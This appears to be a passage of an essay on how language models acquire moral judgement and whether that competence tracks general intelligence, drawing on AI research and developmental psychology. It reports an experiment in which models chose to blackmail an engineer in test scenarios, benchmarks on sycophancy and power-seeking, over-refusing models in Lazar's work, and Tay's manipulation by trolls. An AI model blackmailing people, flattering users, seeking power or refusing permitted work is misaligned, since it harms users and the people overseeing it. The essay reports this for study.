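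A model might still learn only the phrases that people use about morality. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for something more organised inside seven models that had only been pretrained and the same seven after further training. They used moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave each model short scenarios about each concern and recorded its internal activity at the last word as a long list of numbers. To find a "care" direction, they subtracted the average for the other scenarios from the average for the care scenarios. They found directions for the other concerns in the same way.

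Yu and colleagues then ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, and the directions separated the posts in a way that matched the labels. When they added one of the directions to a model's activity, its moral answers shifted as they had predicted, so the directions influence what the model writes. They conclude that this structure arises in pretraining and that later training changes parts of it. This is good evidence that a model can acquire organised moral concepts from learning to predict text alone. It is much weaker evidence about the quality of the model's moral judgements, because a model could tell loyalty from fairness perfectly and still weigh them badly.

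The text also reflects some people's values more than others'. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson and colleagues (2026) had a 2021 version of OpenAI's GPT-3 summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. This version had received little training beyond prediction. It recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. It did better with documents from the United Nations. GPT-3 was weak by current standards and may have misread some of these texts, but the researchers found that its errors tended to follow predictable cultural patterns.

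Even what people write about AI can affect how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models whose pretraining text differed only in its content about AI systems. Models trained on extra text about AI behaving well were better-behaved assistants, and the difference persisted through later training.

### Example answers

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it does not always answer questions. If a father asks whether he may read his daughter's letters, the model might give him advice, or it might add three more questions as though writing a quiz. Developers therefore train it on questions paired with good answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The model still learns by prediction, but it now predicts the answers.

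Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked how this stage changes models' stances. They put 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, to four models at intervals during training, and had GPT-4o classify each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Training a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised its average probability of a neutral reply about immigration by 0.38, and that probability was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. Training the same model instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks and answers, hardly changed its probability of a neutral reply but raised its probability of a supportive one by 0.15.

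Both collections are general-purpose, and neither focuses on immigration. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the neutrality came from GPT-3.5, which had written the chatbot's side of the WildChat conversations and tended to avoid taking sides. So whoever compiles the example answers can give a model a political stance by accident. But these questions were chosen to be contentious, and it would presumably take much more than a different dataset to make a model approve of breaking promises for convenience.

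*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model already has much of its competence after pretraining, and that getting the model to use it reliably is the harder problem. But in Lazar's coherence test, the text-only model did far worse than the best finished models. This is some reason to think that later training makes a model's judgements more consistent as well as easier to obtain, though the comparison is loose because the models may differ in other ways.

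### Preferences between answers

It is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score. If *s*(A) and *s*(B) are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*(A) − *s*(B))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Suppose answer A advises the worried father to talk to his daughter first, and answer B explains how to open an envelope without leaving a mark. If A scores 2 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1.5. Since e^−1.5 is about 0.22, the probability is 1/1.22, or about 0.82. Scores of 12 and 10.5 would give the same result, because only the difference matters.

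Each comparison changes the scores in proportion to how unexpected it was. If someone chooses A, the program widens the gap with a strength of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If they choose B, it narrows the gap with a strength of 0.82. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. Some newer methods skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly from the comparisons.

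A single score loses a lot of information. The 18 people in a hundred who chose B may have been careless, or they may sincerely believe that parents may open their children's post, but the score is the same either way. It is also the same whether the other 82 chose A because they cared about the daughter's privacy or because they liked the friendlier tone. This stage rewards moral performance regardless of what produced it, so it cannot guarantee moral competence.

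Bhatia and colleagues found that preference training usually changed a model's stances much less than training on example answers had. In the standard collections, the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values, so the model could learn little from the contrast. When the researchers built a collection in which the two answers took clearly different stances, preference training could change the model's stances too. Even with a standard collection, one method raised the probability of supportive replies on climate change by 0.27.

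### Written principles

In 2022 Anthropic published a method called constitutional AI, which replaced part of the human feedback with written principles. A model answered a question, criticised its own answer against a principle, and revised it. The researchers trained the model on the revised answers, and then on a model's judgements about which of two answers fitted the principles better. Anthropic has used such techniques for its Claude models since 2023, according to its announcement *Claude's new constitution*. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that a later version of the method still needed a lot of human work.

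Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reported that in January 2026 Anthropic replaced a simple list of principles with a long document that explains its guidance. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, keep a few firm rules for cases where mistakes would have severe consequences. Otherwise they prefer good judgement, partly because rules fail in situations that nobody anticipated. They also worry that a rule might teach unintended lessons. If developers trained Claude to recommend professional help whenever somebody mentioned their feelings, even when this wouldn't help the person, Claude might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people.

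*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic turns the constitution into training data. Claude invents a user with a difficult problem, such as a copyright dispute over something an AI produced, and improves the wording of the user's request. It drafts a reply, then reviews the whole exchange alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrites the reply to fit. The developers train a model on the final version.

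The rewriting makes a large difference. Kutasov and colleagues tested the trained models in invented scenarios where they could do something unethical, such as blackmail an engineer. Models trained on the rewritten replies did so about 1 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for models trained without the final rewrite. In another experiment, training on examples in which an AI did the right thing reduced the rate from 22 to 15 per cent, while examples in which it also reasoned about the ethics of the situation reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. These are a company's tests of its own models, and they measure conduct rather than judgement, but the results fit the idea that a learner who knows the reason for a verdict can extend it to new cases.

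OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar role, though the company wrote it mainly for people to read. It combines a few rules that no user can override with many more defaults that users can change. For example, ChatGPT will usually write a mock insult if a user asks for one, despite a default against abuse. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) considers whether an advanced AI could work all of this out from a goal like "be helpful and safe". The company argues that in ethics, "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make".

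That answer is compatible with step 1 of the diary argument, because a system can learn what most people think about diaries without knowing how to settle the questions they disagree on. OpenAI's point is a stronger objection to Mitchell, who expected a generally intelligent machine to develop sensible values along with the rest of its intelligence.

### What happens when someone corrects the assistant

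When the mother tells the assistant that letters are private, her words become part of the conversation's text, which the model uses to generate each new reply. Its parameters don't change, because training isn't normally under way during a conversation. The assistant may apply her point to text messages and medical records for the rest of the conversation, but the next one starts with the same parameters and without her words.

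Askell and colleagues list Claude's possible lack of lasting memory among its differences from a person. Many products work around this by saving notes and inserting them into later conversations. OpenAI classes memory as a feature of the product surrounding the model. This distinction matters because the lesson is lost if the family deletes the note about letters.

This suggests another explanation for the assistant's original failure. The assistant left the diary alone for a week, so something from the first conversation must have lasted. If the product saved the note "Do not read the diary" but not the reason, the assistant could have understood privacy on the first evening and still opened the letters a week later.

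Changing the parameters requires more training, and *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes one way to turn temporary instructions into lasting ones. The researchers first trained an open model, gpt-oss-20b, on invented documents about a set of rules. Next, they had the model answer questions with the rules in view and kept the answers that followed them. They then trained the model on the same questions and answers with the rules removed, so it had to learn to give those answers without consulting the rules. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged new answers against the rules, and its judgements served as rewards.

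A family cannot do any of this by chatting. The developer might later include their conversation in its training data, but it would be a tiny part of the total. Conversation may also not be the best format for lasting lessons. Kutasov and colleagues rewrote documents about Claude's constitution as questions and answers, and trained separate models on each version. The models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better, although the difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers suspect that models get used to absorbing facts from documents during pretraining, and that they learn from conversations mainly how to use what they already know.

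An assistant that handles the diary, the letters and the neighbour's ladder perfectly may have learned all of that in pretraining and none of it from the mother. If it correctly applies the invented village's custom to a new case, it has learned something in conversation, but it may not retain it in the next conversation.

According to step 1, anything with general intelligence can learn ordinary moral judgements from dialogue, but how long the learning must last is unspecified. If it must outlast the conversation, a developer could make even the most capable model fail the test by switching off its memory. By steps 1 to 5, the model would then lack general intelligence and be harmless, although its other abilities would be unchanged. The argument is reasonable only if temporary learning counts. The mother should therefore ask about the letters while her explanation about the diary is still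 part of the conversation.

### Robots that people can teach

Some researchers have tried to build machines that remember what people tell them. Malle and Scheutz, who divided a robot's moral competence into five parts, have worked on robots that learn norms through instruction. They treat a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a particular context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and expect others to. A robot of this kind, if told "Don't talk loudly in the library", would store the place, the action and the prohibition. It would then consider the rule whenever it planned what to do in a library.

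A stored rule like this lasts, and its owner can inspect it, but it covers only the cases the instruction covered. A robot that had learned to be quiet in libraries would not also be quiet at a funeral unless it understood the reason for being quiet. Conversation can supply facts as well as rules. In a demonstration from Scheutz's laboratory, a small robot refused to walk forward because it would have fallen off a table, but agreed after the experimenter promised to catch it.

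Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed Quixote, a method that rewards an artificial agent for acting as people do in stories. It builds on an earlier system that worked out typical sequences of events from stories collected from the public. Rodriguez describes, in *Worried about killer robots?*, a test in which a robot had to fetch drugs from a pharmacy. A robot with no knowledge of human norms might rob the pharmacy because robbery is quicker, but with the rewards from the stories, this one learned to go to the bank for money first.

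A made-up example shows how this works and where it could fail. Suppose the robot loses one point per minute, robbery takes 10 minutes and paying takes 25. Robbery scores −10 and paying scores −25, so the robot steals. If following the stories earns 20 points, paying scores −5 and the robot pays. But if the errand becomes urgent and the robot loses two points per minute, robbery scores −20 and paying scores −30, even with the 20 points added. The robot steals again, because it has learned that paying is worth 20 points but has learned nothing about the pharmacist. Riedl and Harrison said the technique suited robots with limited purposes, for which designers can choose the numbers with some care.

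Developers still teach with stories, on a much larger scale. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 machine-written stories to their training documents. The stories portrayed emotionally healthy characters and explained why they acted as they did, often in ordinary situations such as an awkward conversation. Adding the stories reduced unethical choices in the test scenarios by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know which features of the stories matter.

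In *Raising good robots*, a 2017 essay, the philosopher Regina Rini compares teaching morality to a machine with bringing up a teenager. She thinks a few fixed laws aren't enough, because somebody has to interpret them. One of her examples is a pianist with gangrene who would rather die than lose her hand. A robot surgeon couldn't decide whether to amputate just by following a law against causing harm, and Rini argues that it would need to understand why a person might feel that way. But she thinks it would be wrong to force intelligent machines to copy human morality for ever. In her view, people should argue with them, as good parents do, and accept some disagreement as long as the machines can give intelligible reasons and pose no obvious, immediate danger.

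This kind of upbringing needs a learner that remembers past arguments, which a model with fixed parameters can do only if the product stores notes. Askell and colleagues also compare their work with parenting, but add that Anthropic has far more influence over Claude than parents have over a child, and that it has a commercial motive. Rini's condition about reasons may be too lenient for household use. "I opened her letters because I was worried about her" is an intelligible reason, but the daughter would still have good grounds to object.

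### Learning from the wrong people

Being easy to teach can be a disadvantage. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn how young people talk by chatting with them. Rini recounts that internet trolls targeted it, and within hours it was praising photographs of Hitler and using ethnic slurs. Microsoft shut it down and apologised. Some of the worst tweets only repeated what users had told Tay to say, so they are poor evidence of learning. But Tay had no reliable way to tell good teachers from malicious ones.

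A household assistant could have the same weakness. If it readily accepts the mother's explanation about letters, it might also accept a visitor's claim that anyone may open letters left in the hall. Fixed parameters limit the damage, because the false lesson lasts only until the conversation ends or someone deletes the note. A tester should therefore check whether the assistant resists bad moral lessons as well as learning good ones.

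Machines can also infer what people value by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would make that behaviour sensible. If the mother walks past her daughter's unopened letters every morning, the program might infer that she values privacy, but she might also be uninterested or in a hurry. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, including one that is the same for every outcome, since any action would then be equally good. Asking her would rule out some of these. People also do things they think are wrong. A program that watched a father secretly reading the diary would learn what he does, which may differ from what he thinks is right.

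### Who chooses the morality

One objection to this training is that whoever writes the feedback chooses the morality. The model learns what a company's staff and contractors approve of, which the company then describes as human values. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 research papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never defined values. The papers relied heavily on preferences instead, which can reduce a complicated, culturally specific idea to a choice between two answers. Ahmed and colleagues also worry that as models replace human annotators, people may lose other ways of contesting the values used in training.

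Developers accept part of the criticism. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not fully neutral between ethical positions, and say they aim for judgements that a wide range of people could be reasonably comfortable with. OpenAI prefers that its models follow instructions, within limits, rather than decide for themselves what is good for society, because otherwise the company would be settling moral questions for everyone. It publishes the Model Spec so that people can object to it, and says that public feedback has led to many changes. This is better than secrecy, but the public can only comment on decisions that the company makes.

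The objection is strongest on contested subjects such as immigration, where Bhatia and colleagues showed that the choice of examples can change a model's stance. It is much weaker for ordinary moral judgements, because almost any group of annotators from the family's community would agree that the assistant should leave the letters alone. Children also learn their first morality from people they did not choose, and we still accept that they have learned some morality.

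Leaving out the feedback would not make a model neutral either. GPT-3 had received very little feedback when it recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty.

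## How moral competence and general intelligence vary together in people and machines

If moral competence and general intelligence depend on each other, people and machines with more of one should usually have more of the other. The sufficiency claim is stricter, since it implies that everyone with general intelligence can learn ordinary moral judgements, while the necessity claim implies that nobody without general intelligence will be morally competent across everyday life. Psychologists tested related ideas on people long before anyone could test them on language models.

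### Kohlberg's ceiling

Crain (1985) writes in *Theories of Development* that the psychologist Jean Piaget found a change in children's moral thinking between about 10 and 12. Younger children judge an act mainly by the damage it does, so they may think breaking ten plates while laying the table is worse than breaking one in a temper. Older children are more likely to consider motives. They also begin to reason abstractly at this age, and that ability keeps developing until at least 16.

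Lawrence Kohlberg expected moral thinking to keep developing through adolescence. He first interviewed 72 boys in Chicago, aged 10, 13 and 16. He gave them dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug from a chemist to save his wife's life, and he scored their reasons rather than their verdicts. "He would go to prison" counts as an early stage of moral reasoning, whether the boy is for or against the theft, while weighing the wife's life against the chemist's property counts as a later one.

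Kohlberg concluded that advanced moral reasoning requires advanced logical reasoning. In a passage quoted in *Kohlberg’s Theory of Moral Reasoning*, he writes that a person's logical stage "puts a certain ceiling on the moral stage he can attain". Czyżowska (2013) states the hypothesis in *O związkach między rozwojem poznawczym i rozumowaniem moralnym* as the claim that cognitive development is necessary but not sufficient for moral development.

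This neither confirms the necessity claim nor refutes the sufficiency claim, because Kohlberg was writing about advanced moral reasoning. His ceiling applies to that reasoning, and a boy at an early stage can still know that stealing is wrong. When Kohlberg says that logic is not sufficient, he means that a good logician may not have reached the later moral stages, whereas the sufficiency claim requires only that the logician could learn ordinary moral judgements.

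A correlation between logic scores and moral scores would not be enough to test Kohlberg's hypothesis either. Imagine two towns, each with 100 adults who have taken both kinds of test:

| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced in both | 30 | 38 |
| Advanced in logic only | 30 | 12 |
| Advanced in moral reasoning only | 0 | 12 |
| Advanced in neither | 40 | 38 |
| Correlation | 0.53 | 0.52 |

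In Town A, everyone who reasons well about morality also reasons well about logic, as Kohlberg predicts, but in Town B, 12 people reason well about morality and not about logic. The correlations are almost identical, so publishing only the correlations would leave out this important difference. Neither correlation would show that logical ability improves moral reasoning, since good schools might improve both.

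### Intelligence and the Defining Issues Test

Much of the later research used the Defining Issues Test (DIT), which replaces Kohlberg's interviews with multiple choice. People read a dilemma, then rate and rank considerations by moral importance. The University of Alabama's *About the DIT* defends this format by arguing that people's explanations in interviews may be unreliable, since people have limited insight into their own thinking.

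Suppose DIT scores and intelligence scores have a correlation of 0.4. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with variation in the other, so the two tests would share 16 per cent of their variance (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The other 84 per cent of the variation in DIT scores would come from elsewhere, including upbringing, education and the imprecision of the tests. This would be a fairly strong correlation for psychology, but many intelligent people would still score badly on the DIT.

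Researchers disagree on the true figure, and Derryberry, Jones and colleagues (2007) start from the differences among earlier findings in *Assessing the relationship among Defining Issues Test scores*. In *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) report two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5 per cent for intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher on the test than others their age and college freshmen four or five years older.

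The main difficulty in interpreting the correlation between intelligence and scores on the Defining Issues Test (DIT) is that the test also requires verbal ability. Test-takers have to understand a written dilemma and a list of fairly abstract statements about it, so a teenager who reads exceptionally well has an advantage even if her moral thinking is unremarkable. Some psychologists have argued that the test measures nothing beyond verbal ability. If they are right, the correlation is between two tests of intelligence and reveals little about morality.

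Studies that compare gifted pupils with their classmates often wrongly equate giftedness with intelligence, according to the critical review *Intelligence and Moral Development*. Schools frequently choose pupils for gifted programmes on a teacher's recommendation, and teachers may recommend pupils who are hard-working or well-behaved. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents* (2023) found only 11 studies on moral development and general intelligence, and no meta-analysis of them.

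There is some evidence that intelligence helps people with difficult moral dilemmas, though it is not very good. It also has limited bearing on the household assistant, because a DIT dilemma sets one moral principle against another, whereas nearly everyone in the family's community agrees about the daughter's letters.

### What young children already know

Small children tell us more about ordinary moral judgement than gifted teenagers do. The psychologists Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana studied whether children can tell a moral wrong from a broken convention by asking, for example, whether an act would still be wrong if no rule forbade it. Young children typically answer that hitting another child would still be wrong, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the school allowed it.

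*Cultivating conscience*, an article on antisocial behaviour in young people, reports that three- and four-year-olds consistently judge acts such as hitting to be wrong in many different situations, years before they can do the abstract reasoning that Piaget and Kohlberg described. The article also cites experiments in which babies of six and ten months reached for a puppet that had helped another puppet rather than one that had got in its way. The findings on three- and four-year-olds are better evidence of early moral judgement, because reaching for a puppet falls well short of judging that something is wrong.

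Beißert and Hasselhorn (2016), in *Individual Differences in Moral Development*, looked for a connection between moral development and measured intelligence in 129 children from south-western Germany, aged between six and nearly nine. They recruited 67 of them from programmes for gifted children. All 129 took an intelligence test that used shape puzzles so that verbal skill would not matter, and their IQ scores ranged from 82 to 145. The children then saw four picture stories, about refusing to share with a needy child, stealing sweets, hiding somebody's property and picking on someone.

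All 129 children said that all four acts were wrong. The researchers then asked why, and counted how often a child gave a moral reason ("it would hurt him") rather than a reason such as fear of the teacher. The correlations between moral reasons and intelligence were −0.12, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.02 for the four stories, and none was statistically significant. Even the largest corresponds to less than 2 per cent of shared variance. Intelligence also did not predict how bad the children expected to feel about doing such things.

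Beißert and Hasselhorn had planned for a sample big enough to detect a correlation of about 0.3, so they could easily have missed a weaker one. They also suggest that children may need a certain amount of intelligence to make these judgements, and that everyone in the study had enough. If so, the results couldn't show that intelligence was needed. They say future work should include younger children and children with lower scores.

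The research on children shows that ordinary moral judgements need much less reasoning ability than an adult has. This gives some support to step 1 of the diary argument, since a machine with broad adult-level abilities would have far more reasoning power than these children. The findings do not refute the necessity claim, because a four-year-old is already a very general learner, who is picking up a language, the layout of her street and the rules of several games all at once.

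### Normal intelligence and impaired moral reasoning

A person who had normal intelligence and good teaching but never learned morality would count against the sufficiency claim. In 1999, neurologists in Iowa described two people who come close. One was a 20-year-old woman who had been run over by a car when she was 15 months old. The other was a 23-year-old man who had a brain tumour removed when he was three months old. Both had damage only to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain.

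The woman and the man both had ordinary scores, between the 25th and 75th percentiles, on six parts of a standard adult intelligence test. The woman's teachers had thought her bright, but she stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly and never expressed remorse. The man threatened people, sometimes assaulted them, and committed clumsy thefts. Both came from stable homes with college-educated parents who gave them a great deal of time, and both had well-adjusted siblings.

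Their reasoning was impaired as well as their behaviour. In a Kohlberg interview, they treated the dilemmas mostly as a matter of avoiding punishment, as a typical ten-year-old does. They missed the main issue in social dilemmas and could think of few ways to settle a quarrel.

The Iowa group had also studied more than 25 people who suffered similar damage as adults. These patients often make disastrous decisions and behave inappropriately, but unlike the two young adults, they seldom steal or attack people. They still know the rules they learned as children and can solve a moral problem when someone puts it to them in words. The neurologists suggested that the two young adults may never have acquired that knowledge.

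In *Arrested development*, Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion about patients with early damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the same region. These patients were more willing than other people to endorse breaking moral rules for their own benefit, while patients whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such behaviour normally. The early-damage patients failed at ordinary moral judgement, not just at sophisticated reasoning. One of them said it would be fine to lie on a résumé or to harm an annoying boss, according to the University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical*.

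Damage to the prefrontal cortex in adulthood does have some effect on moral judgement. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, studied six patients with such damage on both sides of the brain. The patients were unusually ready to approve of harming one person for a greater total benefit. But some philosophers defend that position, and it departs much less from common opinion than seeing nothing wrong with hurting one's boss.

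The great strength of the early cases as evidence against the sufficiency claim is that the people in them received about 20 years of the kind of teaching that the mother gives the assistant, and neither that nor special programmes in adolescence worked. If general intelligence means scoring normally on an IQ test, these people are fairly good candidates for the cell of the grid that should be empty under the claim.

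The 1999 study is limited evidence, though. It had two participants, and its authors knew of only two earlier reports of such early damage, neither with precise information about the brain. The damage also affected more than morality. Both patients did very badly on a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead. They also played a card game with four decks, two paying $100 a card and two paying $50. After penalties, ten cards from a $100 deck lost the player $250 overall, while ten from a $50 deck earned $250. Healthy players gradually moved to the $50 decks, but the two patients kept choosing the $100 ones.

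So the patients had trouble learning from bad experiences in general, including losing play money. Someone who defines general intelligence as the ability to learn across all domains could reasonably reply that the patients lacked part of it, so the claim still holds. But on that definition, normal scores in vocabulary, arithmetic and reasoning are not enough to establish general intelligence, and a defender of the diary argument would have to explain why a machine with the same gap would be harmless.

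### Ethics benchmarks and general capability

Researchers can give dozens of language models the same tests. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) wanted to know whether popular measures of AI safety were actually measures of general capability. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language, then calculated the single weighted combination of scores that best captured the differences between the models. This combination accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in scores, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

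They then compared the models' capability ranking with their rankings on three ethics benchmarks. They arranged the scores so that higher was better on each benchmark, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse. They made the same comparison using training computation in place of capability for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training computation |
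|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.499 | −0.316 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.668 | −0.668 |

The figure for MACHIAVELLI was −0.461 for seeking power and −0.530 for ethical violations. Both MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how a model tends to behave, which depends on more than its knowledge.

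ETHICS, the dataset by Hendrycks and colleagues, is the benchmark closest to ordinary moral judgement. Models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.822 with their capabilities score, so the two shared about 68 per cent of their variance. The correlation for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.777. So in these models, knowing what people think about everyday conduct correlated with general ability at least as closely as knowing graduate-level science did.

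This correlation is much stronger than any Beißert and Hasselhorn found in children, partly because the models differed from one another much more than the children did. One model had half a billion parameters, and another combined eight networks of up to 22 billion parameters each. The smallest models were poor at everything. A group of children that included newborns would also show a strong correlation between intelligence and moral judgement.

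The result doesn't show that general ability produces moral knowledge. Developers who spend more on training give their model more text about chemistry and more text about family quarrels, and the model may learn about each separately. Similarly, taller schoolchildren know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age. To find out whether moral knowledge depends on general ability, researchers would have to train large models on text without any moral content and then see how readily the models learned about morality.

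### Agreement with people as models grow

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, studied the effect of size more directly, using 75 versions of language models with 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters. Each model judged 5,000 or 10,000 dilemmas, choosing which group a self-driving car should spare. Takemoto measured how much each of nine factors, such as the number of people or their age, changed the model's choices, and compared the results with those from an online experiment that had collected 40 million human decisions.

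The comparison gives a distance from human preferences, which is zero for a model that matches people exactly. Suppose there were only two factors. The probability that people spare a group rises by 0.5 if the group is larger and by 0.6 if it consists of humans rather than pets, while for a model it rises by only 0.2 in each case. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

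Larger models were closer to people, with a rank correlation of −0.73 between size and distance. If *D* is the distance and *S* the number of parameters, the best-fitting curve was

*D* ∝ *S*^−0.10.

Making a model ten times larger cuts its distance from people by about 21 per cent (a factor of 10^−0.10), and halving the distance takes a model a thousand times larger. Size accounted for half of the variation between models, and the smallest models varied most. Models that wrote out extended reasoning before answering were closer to people than those that did not, and small models gained the most from this. After Takemoto controlled for size and reasoning, newer models did no better than older ones, although nearly all the models came from 2024 and 2025.

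Some of this trend may have little to do with morality. A model that chose at random would show no effect of any factor, which would put it far from people. Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the options was enough to bring small models close to random choice on this kind of question. Larger models may therefore do better partly because they can handle the format. Being closer to the public is also not always better, because one of the nine factors is whether pedestrians are fit or overweight, which a good judge would ignore.

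*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) compares how the moral ratings of small and large models change when emotional content is added to descriptions of everyday situations. Positive emotions generally made models rate an action as more acceptable, and negative emotions less acceptable. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, changed its rating by three points or more in over 20 per cent of the cases with negative emotions. The larger models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, rarely made more than a small change.

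The researchers also had four people rate 100 of the situations in each version. Unlike the models, these people did not count negative emotion against the action, and they may have read it as a sign of extenuating circumstances. Four raters are very few, but the difference suggests that a larger model can be steadier than a small one without responding to emotion as people do.

Some evidence points the other way. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave models from most of the major developers a questionnaire about the concerns in moral foundations theory, such as care, loyalty and authority. The more capable the models were, the more their answers differed from those of a nationally representative sample of people. But Yu and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which larger models matched human moral and political values more closely.

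These results may not conflict. A questionnaire about loyalty and authority measures how much weight people give to certain considerations, and people in the same community often disagree about that. Two neighbours can disagree about the importance of respecting authority and still agree that nobody should open the daughter's letters. A capable model's judgments could likewise match nearly everyone's in ordinary cases, even if it gives much more weight to care, and much less to authority, than the average person does.

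*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) supports this reading. It compared models with human annotators on both their verdicts and the moral grounds they selected for them. On common-sense morality, several models agreed with the majority's verdict more than 90 per cent of the time. Across all subjects, the best openly available model agreed with the majority in 85.9 per cent of cases, close to the 88.1 per cent agreement among the annotators. But the models and the annotators selected the moral grounds in different proportions. The effect of model size also varied by subject.

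This matters for moral competence because a model that agrees with the majority for different reasons could disagree with it when the case changes. However, the reason a model or an annotator selects from a list is weak evidence of what produced the verdict.

Capable models, like small children, agree with common moral verdicts so often that they have little room to improve. Further ability could still improve difficult moral reasoning, which includes weighing a dozen considerations, noticing the one that matters, and keeping judgements consistent from case to case. Lazar found that even the best models fall short on consistency. If Kohlberg's ceiling exists in machines, it probably limits this kind of reasoning rather than the ability to learn simple rules, such as that letters are private.

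### What a moral failure reveals about other abilities

Step 3 of the diary argument is an inference from the assistant's moral failure to its lack of general intelligence. That inference is stronger the more closely the two abilities correlate in systems like the assistant. Suppose both abilities follow a bell curve, and a system scores two standard deviations below average on a moral test, in roughly the lowest 2 per cent. Its expected general ability, measured in standard deviations from the average, is then −2 times the correlation, though actual scores will vary around that figure.

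| Correlation | Shared variance | Expected general ability | Chance that its general ability is above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | Average | 50% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 0.8 standard deviations below | 19% |
| 0.822 | 68% | 1.6 standard deviations below | 0.2% |

With a correlation of 0.4, nearly one in five of the systems that failed so badly would still be above average overall, compared with only about one in 500 with the correlation that Ren and colleagues found for ETHICS. So if the family's assistant is an ordinary language model and really can't grasp that letters are private, it is very probably weak at most other things too.

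That conclusion applies only to systems that resemble the ones in the comparison. AlphaGo would fail any moral test because it cannot read the questions, but it would still beat every human at Go, so its test result can't be used to judge how well it plays. Calculators and chess programs are also far better than people at one task and useless at nearly all others. This unevenness is easier to forget with a machine that talks, since people who talk well can usually do many other things too.

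Language models are less uneven than that, but the capabilities score in Ren and colleagues' study still left 29 per cent of the variation unexplained. A developer can also make one ability much worse without affecting the others, as Lazar found with models that refused to help anyone get round even an absurd rule. Such a model would answer some moral questions badly but still do well in chemistry.

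"Below average" is also relative to the group being compared. The capabilities scores come from chat models available in 2024, and developers have since released far stronger ones. A model near the bottom of this year's ranking might have been near the top in 2024. A poor moral score could show that an assistant is weak for its generation, but step 4 depends on the assistant being too weak to cause harm.

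### The order in which abilities arrive

Language models could make everyday moral judgements before they were good at advanced science. In 2021, Delphi's verdicts on everyday moral cases were mostly acceptable, while no language model could reliably work through graduate-level physics. The comparison is rough, because there is no common scale for everyday morals and physics, and Delphi made some terrible mistakes. But language models took several more years to become reliable at physics of that level, which is a long time in this field.

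The order makes sense given what these models learn from. People write constantly about who was rude to whom, who broke a promise and whether it was fair, and giving the common verdict on a common situation doesn't require a long calculation. People write much less about quantum chemistry, where a correct answer may depend on a long calculation with no mistakes.

Children also learn that hitting is wrong long before they learn algebra, but they learn it by living with other people and sometimes being hit. In both cases, the learner first picks up what its surroundings repeat most often. Intelligence itself doesn't require moral judgement to come first. AlphaGo became superhuman at Go without any moral judgement, and the imaginary engineering agent would master turbines before learning what a diary is.

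We should therefore expect a system trained mainly on human text to know that letters are private well before it can do anything remarkable in a laboratory. If such a system were brilliant at chemistry and still opened the letters after several explanations, the family should suspect a lost note, odd training or a lack of interest in what they want before concluding that it was stupid. There is no reason to expect a system trained mainly on simulations, molecular data or computer code to acquire moral knowledge first, and we could infer very little about its other abilities from the lack of that knowledge.

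## Knowing what is right and acting on it

An assistant that works out for itself that letters are as private as a diary has shown good moral judgement. The claim that it is therefore safe depends on a further premise, that a system won't do what it judges to be wrong, or will at least be reluctant to.

### Whether a judgement motivates by itself

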